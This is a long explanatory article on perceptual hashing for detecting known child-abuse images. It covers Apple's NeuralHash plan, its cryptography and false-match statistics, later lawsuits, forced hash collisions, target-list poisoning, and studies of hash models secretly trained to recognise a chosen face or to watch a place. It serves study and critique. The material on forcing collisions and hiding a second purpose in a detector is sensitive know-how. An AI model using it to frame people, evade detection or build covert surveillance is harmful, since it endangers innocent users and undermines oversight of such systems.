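Strict matching can miss altered copies of known images, and people alter pictures both accidentally and on purpose. Earlier tests that McKeown and Buchanan review found that ordinary JPEG compression had little effect on common hashes, while mirroring, rotating and cropping had much more. Another test compared photos with the thumbnails that Windows makes of them. Neither of the two hashes tested achieved an acceptable balance between false and missed matches alone, but requiring both to match might have. Apple's plan also included a second hash.

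### Apple's plan for iCloud Photos

Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) announced a system to find known CSAM in photos that users uploaded to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. An ordinary family photo of a child in the bath would not match the list of known images, except by error. Users could stop the scanning by turning off iCloud Photos.

*Overview of Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, on the security blog Educated Guesswork, found this limit puzzling because iCloud photos did not have end-to-end encryption at the time, so Apple could have scanned them on its own servers. One possible explanation was that Apple planned to encrypt the library and wanted a way to keep looking for CSAM afterwards.

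The phone first computes a hash of the photo, called a NeuralHash. A neural network converts the picture into a list of numbers that should change little when someone resizes, crops or recompresses it. Planes then divide the space of possible lists. The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) explains that each bit of the hash records, in effect, which side of a plane the picture falls on. Apple stressed that NeuralHash had learned nothing about CSAM and was meant only to recognise the same picture again.

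**Hiding the list.** Apple could not compile the list itself, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess CSAM. Apple would instead receive hashes from NCMEC and from organisations in other countries. It would then blind the hashes (scramble them with a secret number) and put them in a table on every phone, with random values in the empty rows. The phone's owner could not read the entries or learn which hashes were safe, so they could not use the table to find out which pictures to alter.

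The next step is private set intersection, a calculation that finds the items two parties have in common without revealing the others. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) gives the mathematics, which uses points on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a number, but it cannot in practice work out the number from the result.

Apple picks a secret number α. It converts each listed hash *x* into a point *H(x)* and puts *P = αH(x)* in the table. It also gives the phone *L = αG*, where *G* is a public point. For a photo with hash *y*, the phone goes to the row that *y* indicates, takes the value *P* it finds there, picks random numbers β and γ, and computes:

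*Q = βH(y) + γG*

*S = βP + γL*

The phone makes an encryption key from *S* and locks the photo's data with it. It sends Apple the locked data and *Q*, but not *S*. Apple multiplies *Q* by α. If *x* and *y* are equal, then *αQ = βαH(y) + γαG = βP + γL = S*, and Apple can make the same key. If they differ, *αQ* has no useful relation to *S* and the data stays locked. The phone does not know α, so it cannot tell whether the photo matched.

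This calculation works only if the two hashes are identical, whereas PDQ tolerates a distance of 30. If the hashes differ by one bit, Apple's key is as useless as it would be for an unrelated photo. NeuralHash therefore had to give edited copies exactly the same hash, as in Apple's example of a colour photo and its black-and-white version. If a picture was close to one of the dividing planes, a small edit could move it across, changing its hash so that it went undetected.

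Even an unedited copy of a known image might not match. A later Educated Guesswork post relays a developer's observation that different Apple devices compute slightly different NeuralHashes for the same image, because rounding errors build up over the network's 200 or more layers. Apple would have had to make the results consistent or list every variant.

Apple called the encrypted data a safety voucher. The phone would send one with every uploaded photo, whether or not the photo matched. A second layer of encryption inside the first protected the NeuralHash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution version of the photo. All of an account's photos shared the same inner key, and each voucher held only a share of that key.

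The sharing method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. More complicated curves take more points to determine, so a designer can make the required number as large as desired. Apple expected to set it at about 30 matches. With fewer, Apple could learn nothing about the key from the shares and could not open any of the visual derivatives.

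Removing the outer lock would otherwise show Apple how many vouchers had matched, so phones would also send some synthetic vouchers that looked like matches but contained no valid share. Bhowmick and colleagues explain that Apple's servers could not tell these from real matches below the threshold. The servers would still see the combined total, which sets an upper limit on the number of real matches. Educated Guesswork adds that anyone who knew how often phones made synthetic vouchers could estimate that number.

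Years later Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk, in *Analyzing Cryptography in Context*, found a more serious leak in the way Apple stores photos. To save space, Apple uses convergent encryption, in which identical files produce identical encrypted files. Suppose Alice has one listed image, and Bob has the same file among more than 30 listed images. Bob is over the threshold, so Apple learns what his encrypted file contains. It can then find the same encrypted file in Alice's account, although she is far below the threshold. Canetti and colleagues think Apple would probably have a legal duty to report this. The leak requires files that are identical bit for bit, but forwarding a picture often produces such a copy. Apple's proof about its matching protocol does not rule out the leak, even if it is correct, because it did not cover storage.

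Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would compare the visual derivatives with the known images again, using a second, independent perceptual hash. Apple added this second check mainly to catch pictures altered to trigger a false NeuralHash match. Human reviewers would then look at the derivatives. If they saw CSAM, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal.

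Apple said in its public summary that the reviewers would confirm a match. The more precise *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) says that the reviewers would have no original images to compare, so they would judge only whether the pictures showed CSAM. This is the stronger safeguard. If a government slipped a protest poster onto the list, a reviewer checking for a match would confirm it, but one checking for CSAM would reject it.

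### The chance of a false flag

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photographs that were not CSAM and found three false matches with NCMEC's list. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. Apple described this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one. The margin is still generous. With only three errors observed, the true rate for similar photos might plausibly be as high as nine in 100 million, but it is very unlikely to reach the 100 in 100 million that Apple assumed.

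Apple also reported no false matches in about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography. This is limited evidence, because the result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about six in a million, which is higher than Apple assumed.

At Apple's assumed rate of one false match per million photos, the expected number of false matches in a library of 20,000 innocent photos is 20,000 × 0.000001 = 0.02, so about one such library in 50 would contain at least one. If Apple flagged people after a single match, it would wrongly flag about two million of every 100 million people with libraries of this size.

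Requiring 30 matches changes this completely. For rare, independent events with an expected number λ, the chance of at least *k* is approximately λ^k / k! when λ is much smaller than 1. Here that is:

*0.02^30 / 30! ≈ 4 × 10^-84*

This is far below the limit Apple promised for any account, one in a trillion (10^-12). For 20,000 photos, a threshold of six would have met the promise. Apple says it chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest real one. Its figures imply that 30 is about right for a library of nearly six million photos.

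The calculation assumes that false matches are independent, meaning that a false match for one photo makes a false match for the next no more likely. But people's libraries often contain near-duplicates, such as ten pictures of a child on a swing taken in one burst. If one of them happens to match a listed hash, the others may well match it too.

Suppose that the 20,000 photos consist of 2,000 bursts of ten, and that either all the photos in a burst falsely match or none do. Three falsely matching bursts would then reach the threshold. The expected number of such bursts is 0.002, and the chance of at least three is about 0.002^3 / 6, or one in 750 million. That is still rare, but it is more than a thousand times the rate Apple promised. The assumption about bursts is deliberately extreme, and the second hash and the reviewers would still check these photos before any report. But the example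 shows that 4 × 10^-84 describes the model of a photo library more than anyone's actual photos. The assumption that false matches are independent fails entirely if someone makes them deliberately.

### What users could have checked

The usual objection to the plan was that the same system could search for anything. As Educated Guesswork put it, the system just processes images, and Apple could as easily add a piece of digital art to the list to find everyone who had copied it. Apple answered with promises about its conduct and with features that outsiders could partly verify.

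In *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), Apple promised to refuse any government's demand to add other images to the list. Nobody can verify in advance that it would refuse. Canetti and colleagues note that critics doubted Apple could hold out indefinitely, since it had made concessions to governments before.

Apple also promised one list for all users. The encrypted list, the NeuralHash software and the threshold would all be part of the signed operating system, and Apple would never update them separately. This was stricter than Google's practice with Chrome, which downloads new models separately from browser updates. Under this plan, researchers could have compared copies of the operating system and looked for differences. But a user with one phone could not see what Apple had sent to others, and a valid signature would not prove that everyone had received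 the same list. Canetti and colleagues found nothing in the matching protocol itself that guaranteed every device the same list.

Apple said it would publish a root hash, a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole encrypted list, for every version of the operating system. Users could compare it with the root hash shown in their phone's settings. If the two matched, the phone held the published list, provided that the settings page displayed the right value. Apple left it to security researchers to confirm that the page did so by inspecting its code. The root hash would have made it harder to give one person a special list, but users could not have learned from it which images were on the common list. They would have seen a matching root hash even if Apple had added a political cartoon to everyone's list.

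Apple planned to guard against that by accepting only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. A mistake by one organisation or pressure from one government would then not be enough to put an image on the list, though two cooperating governments could still do so. Users could not check that the rule was followed, because blinding hides where an entry came from as well as what it shows, and Apple's documents did not name a second organisation.

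An auditor might have done better. Each organisation would supply a statement about the full list it had sent, and Apple would then show the auditor, on Apple's premises, that it had kept only the entries the lists shared. The audit would establish where the hashes came from without exposing them, but it could not show that the original images were illegal, because the auditor would not see those either. Canetti and colleagues say that Apple never specified the audit's details. Researchers have since worked on cryptographic proofs about such lists that would depend less on a chosen auditor.

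*The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), published within days of the announcement, argued that Apple, unlike companies that scan photos on their servers, claimed to offer users privacy in the process, and that without accountability those claims "ring hollow". The root hash and the two-country rule partly answer this criticism, which is too harsh if it means that Apple offered nothing to check. But every check applied only to the system as Apple described it. Apple could have changed the software in a later update to scan photos that never went to iCloud, and users who relied on the settings page would have had no warning.

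### Withdrawal and lawsuits

Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021, about a month after announcing it. iClarified's *Apple Removes References to Controversial CSAM Scanning From Website* reproduces the statement, in which Apple cited feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers and said it would take more time to make improvements. Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos.

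Apple explained the decision more fully in August 2023, in reply to a child-safety group that wanted it to scan iCloud. It argued that scanning everyone's private files would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance for other kinds. Critics had given Apple a similar warning about surveillance two years earlier, when it maintained that its design prevented such expansion.

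Apple kept a different feature from the same announcement, Communication Safety. Apple's current *Expanded Protections for Children* page says the feature uses a classifier on the device to detect nudity in pictures that children send or receive, blurs those pictures and offers help. It does not compare the pictures with a list of known images. In the 2021 version, parents could choose to be notified if a child under 13 went ahead and viewed or sent such a picture, but the current version notifies nobody.

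Some victims of abuse think that Apple was wrong to cancel its plan. Two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in 2024, saying that images of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years while the company declined to use available technology to find the images. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), reports that they sought to represent about 2,680 victims and claimed $32.8 billion. They also asked the court to make Apple change iCloud.

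Noël Wise, a federal judge in San Jose, California, dismissed the case on 14 July 2026. Wise held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post or store, covered Apple's failure to remove or block the images. Federal law did not require Apple to use or develop technology to look for CSAM. According to Law360's *Apple Again Beats Suit Over CSAM Detection Failures*, Wise also wrote that the victims "deserve better" and called on Apple and lawmakers to act. The plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again in that court, but their lawyer said in mid-July that they were considering an appeal.

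West Virginia's attorney general brought a separate case against Apple under consumer protection law in February 2026. The suit argues that Apple's business practices and design decisions shield CSAM from detection (Dickerson, 2026, *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*). A federal court returned the case to state court in early July, and it was still pending when Wise ruled in California.

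## Hash collisions and false matches

A false match starts with a collision, in which a perceptual hash treats two visibly different images as the same. A collision can happen by chance, or someone can force one by altering an image to produce the match. Apple's one-in-a-trillion promise covered errors that happen by chance, not harmless pictures that someone makes match the list on purpose.

### Why perceptual hashes cannot resist collisions

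Every hash function has collisions, including the cryptographic ones used for digital signatures. NeuralHash produces 96-bit hashes, which allow 2^96 possible values, or about 8 × 10^28. A greyscale picture of only 8 by 8 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 2^512 possible versions, so some pictures must share a hash.

A cryptographic hash is collision-resistant if nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash, even though such pairs exist. With an ideal *n*-bit hash, any two different inputs collide with probability 2^-n. Because *N* inputs form *N(N − 1)/2* pairs, a collision is likely after only about 2^(n/2) inputs, or about 280 trillion for a 96-bit hash. Finding an input that matches one particular hash takes about 2^n attempts.

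A perceptual hash cannot meet this definition because it is supposed to treat a photo and its recompressed copy as the same, even though they are different files. Anyone can therefore produce a collision in the cryptographic sense by resaving a picture.

A more useful requirement would be that nobody can find two different-looking pictures with matching hashes. Tolerance for edits makes this hard to achieve too. Similar pictures have similar perceptual hashes, so a person altering a picture can tell whether its hash is getting closer to the one they want. With a cryptographic hash, they would learn nothing from a failed attempt about what to try next, because any edit scrambles the hash. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* offers this explanation but leaves open whether another design could avoid the problem.

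### Forced collisions

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), researchers at Facebook, showed how serious the problem was a year before Apple announced its plan. In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, they tested nine 256-bit hashes, three that used simple calculations on a shrunken picture and six that used neural networks. They took pairs of pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and tried to alter one picture in each pair slightly so that its hash became identical to the other's. Each test used 1,000 pairs showing different kinds of object and 1,000 showing the same kind.

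The attacks succeeded on 94% to 100% of image pairs, depending on the hash. Unaltered pictures almost never shared a hash. The measured rate was 0.2% for the simplest of the nine hashes and rounded to zero for the others. A hash can therefore produce very few false matches on ordinary photos and still almost always fail against a deliberate attack. The attack success rates assume that the attacker knows exactly how the hash works, so it mattered whether outsiders could obtain Apple's hash function.

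Apple had not released NeuralHash for testing, but Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) reported on 18 August that the code was already in the iPhone system iOS 14.3, which predated Apple's announcement. Someone using the name Asuhariet Ygvar had worked out how it operated and published a tool that converted the model to a standard format. Cory Cornelius then used that work to construct two different pictures with the same NeuralHash. All this happened within about two weeks of the announcement.

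One pair shows that collisions can be forced, but not how reliably. Later in 2021, Lukas Struppek and colleagues forced NeuralHash collisions for about 90% of their test images with only minor visible changes. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older hash, is also vulnerable. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reconstruct its unpublished design and report attack success rates close or equal to 100%.

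### Chance collisions among ordinary photos

The extracted model also let outsiders check how often NeuralHash confuses pictures that nobody has altered. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company, published such a check on 19 August, for which its co-founder Brad Dwyer hashed all 1.43 million pictures in ImageNet and looked for matches. Besides exact duplicates, Dwyer found 595 matches. In nearly all of them NeuralHash was working as intended, for example by matching a picture to its resized or watermarked copy. Only two pairs showed different things, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm.

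Roboflow describes this as two errors in two trillion pairs, but that figure counts every pair twice, so the rate is about one error in 510 billion comparisons. That would match Apple's three false matches in 100 million photos if NCMEC's list had about 15,000 entries, but Dwyer could not find the list's real size. If it was longer than that, Apple's photos collided less often than ImageNet's. Dwyer concluded that Apple's rate was plausible and that NeuralHash worked better than expected.

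A later study of faces is less reassuring. For *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities and as many photos without people. They chose faces because CSAM often contains them and phones hold so many. They found no collisions among the photos without people, but 12 pairs of different face photos had the same NeuralHash. The first collision appeared after about 70,000 photos, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 280 trillion.

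They also tested PhotoDNA. Microsoft has not published the threshold it uses, so they tried two from earlier research, 150 and 175. The rates below are calculated from their counts and Roboflow's.

| Hash and pictures | Pictures | False matches | Rate per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 1,431,168 | 2 | 1 in 510 billion |
| NeuralHash, faces | 202,599 | 12 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
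| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 150 | 202,599 | 1 | 1 in 21 billion |
| PhotoDNA, faces, threshold 175 | 202,599 | 32 | 1 in 640 million |

NeuralHash confused faces about 300 times as often as it confused ImageNet pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace this to the bits of the hash. Ideally, each bit is 1 for half of all pictures and is independent of the other bits. If bit *i* is 1 with probability *p_i*, two pictures agree on it with probability *p_i² + (1 − p_i)²*. This is 50% for a balanced bit but 68% for a bit that is 1 in four-fifths of pictures. Among the face photos, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time. With that imbalance alone, it would still take trillions of photos to expect a collision. The collisions come mostly from bits that tend to change together, so the 96 bits carry about as much information as 31 independent ones.

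More of the face photos collided after heavy blurring, when 588 of them shared a hash with a different picture. This matters for CSAM detection because offenders may blur a face to hide their identity.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million face photos, about 5% would share a NeuralHash with a different photo. The estimate compares every photo with all the others, as if the target list had 100 million entries, so it is not the share of photos that Apple would have falsely matched. Apple's own test suggests that celebrity portraits are an unusually hard case. With a list of 100,000 entries, the rate for celebrity faces would have produced nearly 6,000 false matches among Apple's 100 million photos, but Apple found three. It would have produced about 29 among the 500,000 pornographic pictures that Apple tested, but Apple found none.

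The celebrity photos are mostly frontal portraits, so they resemble one another more than the pictures in a typical phone library. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge this limit. They asked organisations that hold CSAM for access, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. Their study shows that the error rate depends heavily on what people photograph, which Apple's single average hid, but it does not show that the average was wrong.

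It also casts doubt on an often repeated false positive rate for PhotoDNA, which the European Commission put at no more than one in 50 billion in 2023. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the number to 2019 testimony by Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, and found no explanation of how he had reached it. If the figure counts comparisons between two pictures, one error in 21 billion is close to it. However, Microsoft, Farid and NCMEC had set that rate as a requirement for each image, and a company compares each image with an entire list. If the figure applies to each image, the error rate for faces is far above the requirement at the strict threshold and higher still at the looser one.

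The newest comparison covers more hashes but far fewer pictures. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (August 2026) presented DualShield, a method for recognising copies altered to evade detection. To check that it didn't also match unrelated pictures, they tested eight hashes on 2,000 pairs of different pictures drawn from 100 ImageNet photos, counting a match when no more than 20% of the bits differed. Without DualShield, NeuralHash and three other hashes produced no false matches, and two more did so for 0.05% and 0.15% of pairs. The remaining two, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, matched about 6% and 100% of pairs. DualShield barely changed most of these rates.

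Finding no collisions for NeuralHash in 2,000 comparisons provides little evidence about rare errors, since a sample that small would almost never include an event that happens once in billions. The failures of C-PDNA and C-PDQ are more informative. Researchers had trained both to guarantee mathematically that small alterations would not prevent a match, but a hash that matches everything also meets that guarantee and is useless as a detector. Sun and colleagues attribute the 100% collision rate to the configuration they tested, so another threshold might help. Their result still shows why evaluating a hash requires knowing its collision rate as well as its tolerance for edits.

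### What a collision could do to someone

A collision matters most when it leads to a report. If software only blurs a picture and lets the user view it anyway, a false match is only a brief annoyance. Under Apple's plan, enough matches could have led to a closed account and a police investigation.

To frame someone with forced collisions, an attacker would first have needed a hash from the encrypted target list. Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who had a listed image could compute its NeuralHash. The attacker would then have needed to get at least 30 harmless-looking pictures into the victim's iCloud library, for example by sending them to the victim, who would have had to choose to keep them.

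Forcing a hash collision would have been an odd way to frame someone. The people best placed to do it already have CSAM and could plant the real images, which would pass every later check. A forced collision lets an attacker plant images that look innocent enough for the victim to keep, but they would look just as innocent to Apple's reviewers.

The exception is a legal but ambiguous picture, such as one of a young-looking adult in a pornographic scene. Apple's reviewers would have seen reduced versions of the pictures, and in that form such a scene is much harder to judge than a picture of a ski. A false report was therefore unlikely under Apple's design, but possible.

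Attackers could also have targeted the reviewers. Reviewers would have had to check at least 30 pictures for each account over the threshold, or at least 30,000 for 1,000 such accounts. Roboflow compared this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a system with so many requests that it can no longer function. The extra pictures would have delayed genuine cases and tired the reviewers, who would then have made more mistakes.

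Such an attack could also expose private photos. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple could open the reduced version of every matching picture. Most would be the attacker's decoys, but if one of the victim's own photos matched by chance, the reviewers would see it too.

An attacker could also corrupt the target list itself. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer describe how an attacker could alter a forbidden picture so that its hash equals that of a harmless one. When moderators find the forbidden picture and add its hash to the list, the software starts flagging every copy of the harmless picture. The moderators would see no mistake, because the picture they examined really was forbidden. Apple's two-country rule would have made this harder, though the same altered picture could reach organisations in both countries. On a service that deletes matches automatically, an attacker could suppress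 a news photograph this way.

### Which of Apple's safeguards hold up

Apple had prepared for forced collisions before anyone demonstrated one. The security review that described its second, server-side hash dates from 13 August, five days before the extraction became news, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021). After the demonstration, Apple pointed to that hash, the threshold of 30 matches and human review as safeguards.

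Requiring 30 matches protects well against chance errors. Suppose the list has 100,000 entries and someone's 20,000 photos collide with them as often as the celebrity faces collided with one another. That person could expect about 1.2 false matches, nearly 60 times as many as under the error rate Apple called conservative. If the errors are independent, the chance of reaching 30 is still about 10^-31.

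If the photos come in bursts of ten that always match or fail together, about one such library in 4,000 would cross the threshold. This estimate overstates the danger, because NeuralHash often gives near-duplicates different hashes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found at least 4,629 duplicate or very similar photos among the celebrity pictures, and exact matching missed about two-thirds of them. Some were separate shots of someone in almost the same pose, which Apple had not promised to match. But if NeuralHash gives such shots different hashes, a whole burst will seldom produce false matches together.

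Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that large-scale use of NeuralHash would probably flag a substantial number of innocent people. This is a reasonable warning about a system that acts on a single match, but it doesn't follow for Apple's design, which requires 30 matches and human review. They acknowledge that a match threshold and human review can greatly reduce false reports. However, the threshold provides almost no protection against forced collisions, because an attacker only has to repeat the same work 30 times.

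The second hash might have stopped most forced collisions, but no outsider could test it. It would work only if pictures that fool NeuralHash rarely fool the second hash too. Dwyer offered some encouraging evidence. 9to5Mac reports that CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI, could easily distinguish the two pictures in the first demonstration, though nobody had designed them to fool CLIP. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had found that some forced collisions carry over from one neural network to another, so Apple's two hashes might have shared weaknesses if Apple had built them in similar ways.

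Educated Guesswork suggested that Apple publish figures on how often the two hashes made the same mistakes, which it could have done without revealing the second hash. The second hash had to remain secret because an attacker who obtained it could try to fool both at once. It is easier to keep the hash secret on a server than on every iPhone, but it could still leak. Leaks let outsiders run PhotoDNA despite Microsoft's restrictions.

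Human review is Apple's strongest reply to concerns about false matches, because a person can see that a photo of a nail is not CSAM, however the hashes came to match. It does not depend on a secret or on statistical independence. But reviewers may misjudge ambiguous pictures and can check only a limited number of cases carefully, and people lose privacy when a stranger looks at their photos.

Microsoft, which owns PhotoDNA, also advises companies to have people check possible matches. Its report on methods for establishing where pictures and recordings come from, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), states that fingerprinting "is not a viable path to high-confidence validation", partly because of collisions. The report is mainly about AI-generated media, where an error usually results in a wrong label. Checking matters more when a match can lead to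 a criminal accusation.

Child-protection groups accept that false matches happen but deny that they make scanning unacceptable. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection compares detection software to radar guns and airport scanners, which also make mistakes. Society keeps those tools and adds procedures so that mistakes do not harm innocent people. The comparison is fair for chance collisions but weaker for deliberate ones, because a stranger cannot easily make someone else's car appear to be speeding.

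Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, makes a similar case for the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and lists CSAM. Sexton asks for several layers of safeguards, including human oversight and a way for people to challenge false matches. But Sexton also explains hashing with the rule "If two signatures match, the underlying files match." In practice, that is true of SHA-256, a cryptographic hash that Sexton mentions, but not of PhotoDNA, which Sexton discusses later. Police, judges or moderators who rely on the rule could treat a match as proof when it is only a reason to examine the file.

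### Why outsiders had to obtain the models

Apple published its matching protocol, its test results and the reasoning behind its threshold, but not a copy of NeuralHash that others could test. Readers could check the arithmetic but not the error rate behind it. Ygvar extracted the model within days, which let outsiders test it, and nearly everything they have since learned about NeuralHash collisions depends on that access. The same is true of PhotoDNA, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested with leaked code after companies had relied on it for more than a decade.

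Apple and Microsoft had a reason for secrecy, since knowing how a hash works makes it easier to force a collision. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from finding errors that occur without an attacker. Dwyer's ImageNet search and the celebrity study required only running the hash on many pictures. A vendor could allow that through a supervised testing service without publishing the design, although enough such access can also help an attacker.

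Scanning on the device made NeuralHash easier to examine, because Apple had to put the model on phones that researchers owned. Educated Guesswork noted that trying hard to conceal the model would have undercut Apple's claim that researchers could verify the system. The second hash would have stayed on Apple's servers, and its error rate remains unknown.

NeuralHash is still on Apple devices, years after Apple cancelled the scanning plan, and Apple has not disclosed what it is now for. Around the end of 2023, Apple replaced the model on Macs without announcing it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel noticed the change and could run the new version, although nobody had yet worked out its internal design. Like the old model, it produced 12 collisions among the unblurred faces, but it produced more than 1,000 among the heavily blurred ones, compared with 270 for the old model. When they reported their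 findings, Apple reproduced all the results and told them it was investigating solutions.

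## Detectors with a hidden second purpose

The tests of NeuralHash measured how often it mistakes one picture for another, on the assumption that Apple had trained it only to recognise copies. But a detector's maker may also build in a second purpose without telling the people who use or inspect it.

Supporters of client-side scanning often argue that checking a scanner's target list is enough, because the scanner can find only what is on the list. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) recount in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* that supporters describe the scanner as a narrow tool that detects only copies of known illegal pictures.

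This argument rests on three assumptions:

- The software flags a photo only if its hash is close enough to a listed one.
- Two hashes are close only if the photos are versions of the same picture.
- Inspectors can tell what an entry will match by looking at the picture behind it.

Under the matching rule, nothing is flagged without a match. Collisions show that close hashes do not always mean copies, but defenders of the system can treat those as rare errors or outside attacks. Jain and colleagues show that whoever makes the hash function can choose what else will count as a match. Looking at the listed pictures will then mislead an honest inspector about what the system can flag.

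### A hash that also recognises a face

The attacker in their study supplies the hash function to messaging companies, for instance because a government has made scanning compulsory. It also sets the threshold, can add a few pictures to the target list, has photos of the person it wants to find, and receives the pictures that phones flag. Jain and colleagues assume that a child-protection organisation can audit the list, so every picture the attacker adds has to look illegal. They consider this attacker realistic because governments have long sought access to encrypted data, and they cite an account of how the US National Security Agency may have deliberately put a flaw in a cryptographic standard.

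The researchers based their models on the winning entry in a 2021 Facebook contest for detecting copied images. They trained ten ordinary models to recognise only copies, and ten dual-purpose models to recognise both copies and one chosen person, a different person for each model. The table gives the median results.

| Test | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Copy detection, overall score out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
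| Share of edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photos of the chosen person flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people matched to earlier photos of them | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| False matches per million ordinary pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

Adding the second task did not measurably worsen the models' performance on the first. The models flagged about two-thirds of the photos of the chosen person that they had not processed before, though the rate varied widely between people. Only about half of the photos they flagged in the face test showed that person, so a match would have given an investigator a lead, not an identification. Another model, trained to look for all ten people at once, still flagged about half of their photos.

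The model reports a person only once the list contains an entry for them. A hundred portraits among pictures of child abuse would be conspicuous, but Jain and colleagues found that a single entry worked almost as well. That entry could be an unrelated picture, altered slightly to have the hash they needed. They tested this with photos of dogs in place of illegal images. The altered photo looked like the original, and with its hash on the list, the models flagged the same 67.2% of the chosen person's photos.

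An inspector who examined this list would find one more picture that really is illegal, but would miss its link to somebody's face, because that link is in the weights of the hash function. Comparing phones, or checking a root hash of the kind Apple planned, would not reveal the link either, since everyone would have the same model and the same list.

### What an inspector would notice

Someone who suspected such a model might first test whether it recognises faces in general, but this would not expose the dual-purpose models. They did not flag every picture containing a face, and they were slightly worse than the ordinary models at matching photos of people other than their target. Jain and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity for pictures with and without faces and saw no noticeable difference. That is weaker evidence, because it depends on how similar the activity looks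 rather than on a systematic search for hidden functions.

The company running the scanner would not see a suspicious rise in reports, because with a list of a million entries, the dual-purpose models produced about as many false matches on ordinary pictures as the others did. Both rates are far too high for real use. Jain and colleagues estimate that 4.5 billion pictures are sent daily over encrypted services, so 2,774 false matches per million would mean more than 12 million a day. A real operator would need a stricter threshold, but this would not remove the hidden purpose. At the strictest setting in the study, the models found only about a third of the edited copies but still flagged 65.5% of the chosen person's photos.

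Jain and colleagues qualify the word "hidden", writing that "we do not claim that the secondary purpose would be undetectable". Anyone who ran photos of a target through the system would see an unusual number of matches, but they would have to know whom to test. Testing the faces of well-known dissidents might expose a careless attacker, but it would be unlikely to reveal a target who isn't famous.

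### Watching a place through other people's photos

A target list can also serve a second purpose when the hash function works exactly as its maker claims. In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), Hooda, Labunets and colleagues consider an attacker who wants to see inside a particular place, such as a room in an art gallery where visitors take photos. If the list contains hashes close to those of the visitors' photos, their phones will flag the photos, giving the attacker something like a camera in the room.

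The attacker here is a state agency, the police or an insider at the company, and again receives the flagged pictures. The organisation that keeps the target list would reject gallery photos, so the attacker submits pictures that look illegal but have the hashes it needs. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had described this kind of corruption of the list, but here it targets a whole range of possible photos instead of one known picture.

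Animal pictures played the part of illegal images in the experiment. The list had 100,000 entries, of which the researchers had planted 5,000, or 5%. They tested it with photos of four tourist sites from Instagram and with video frames from two rooms they had filmed themselves. These are the shares of visitors' pictures that the system flagged:

| Place | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Room 2 | 85% | 59% |
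| Room 1 | 57% | 29% |
| Leaning Tower of Pisa | 40% | 18% |
| Stonehenge | 37% | 41% |
| Lennon Wall, Prague | 28% | 38% |
| Pyramids of Giza | 23% | 31% |

The study's main result is a rate above 40%, which holds for NeuralHash, with an average of 45% over the six places, but not for PDQ, with an average of 36%. At the tourist sites, both average 32%. Rates were higher in the rooms because the researchers could film them thoroughly beforehand. An attacker with access to a place could do the same.

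The number of planted entries matters more than their share of the list, which was 5% in the experiment, because a photo matches a planted entry regardless of how many other entries there are. Jain and colleagues report that NCMEC's list has more than five million hashes, so 5,000 planted entries would make up at most 0.1% of it and be less conspicuous than in the experiment. But the attacker would still have to get 5,000 different illegal-looking pictures accepted to watch one place, whereas the face-recognising hash required only one.

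The pictures would also be less revealing than those from a real camera. In one test, NeuralHash's detection rate fell from 65% to 22% when someone in the foreground filled a quarter of the frame, and to zero when they filled more than about 35%, so it would miss most close portraits. Rearranged furniture and changed lighting also lowered the rate. But the attacker would still learn who had been there if the scanner reported the account along with the picture.

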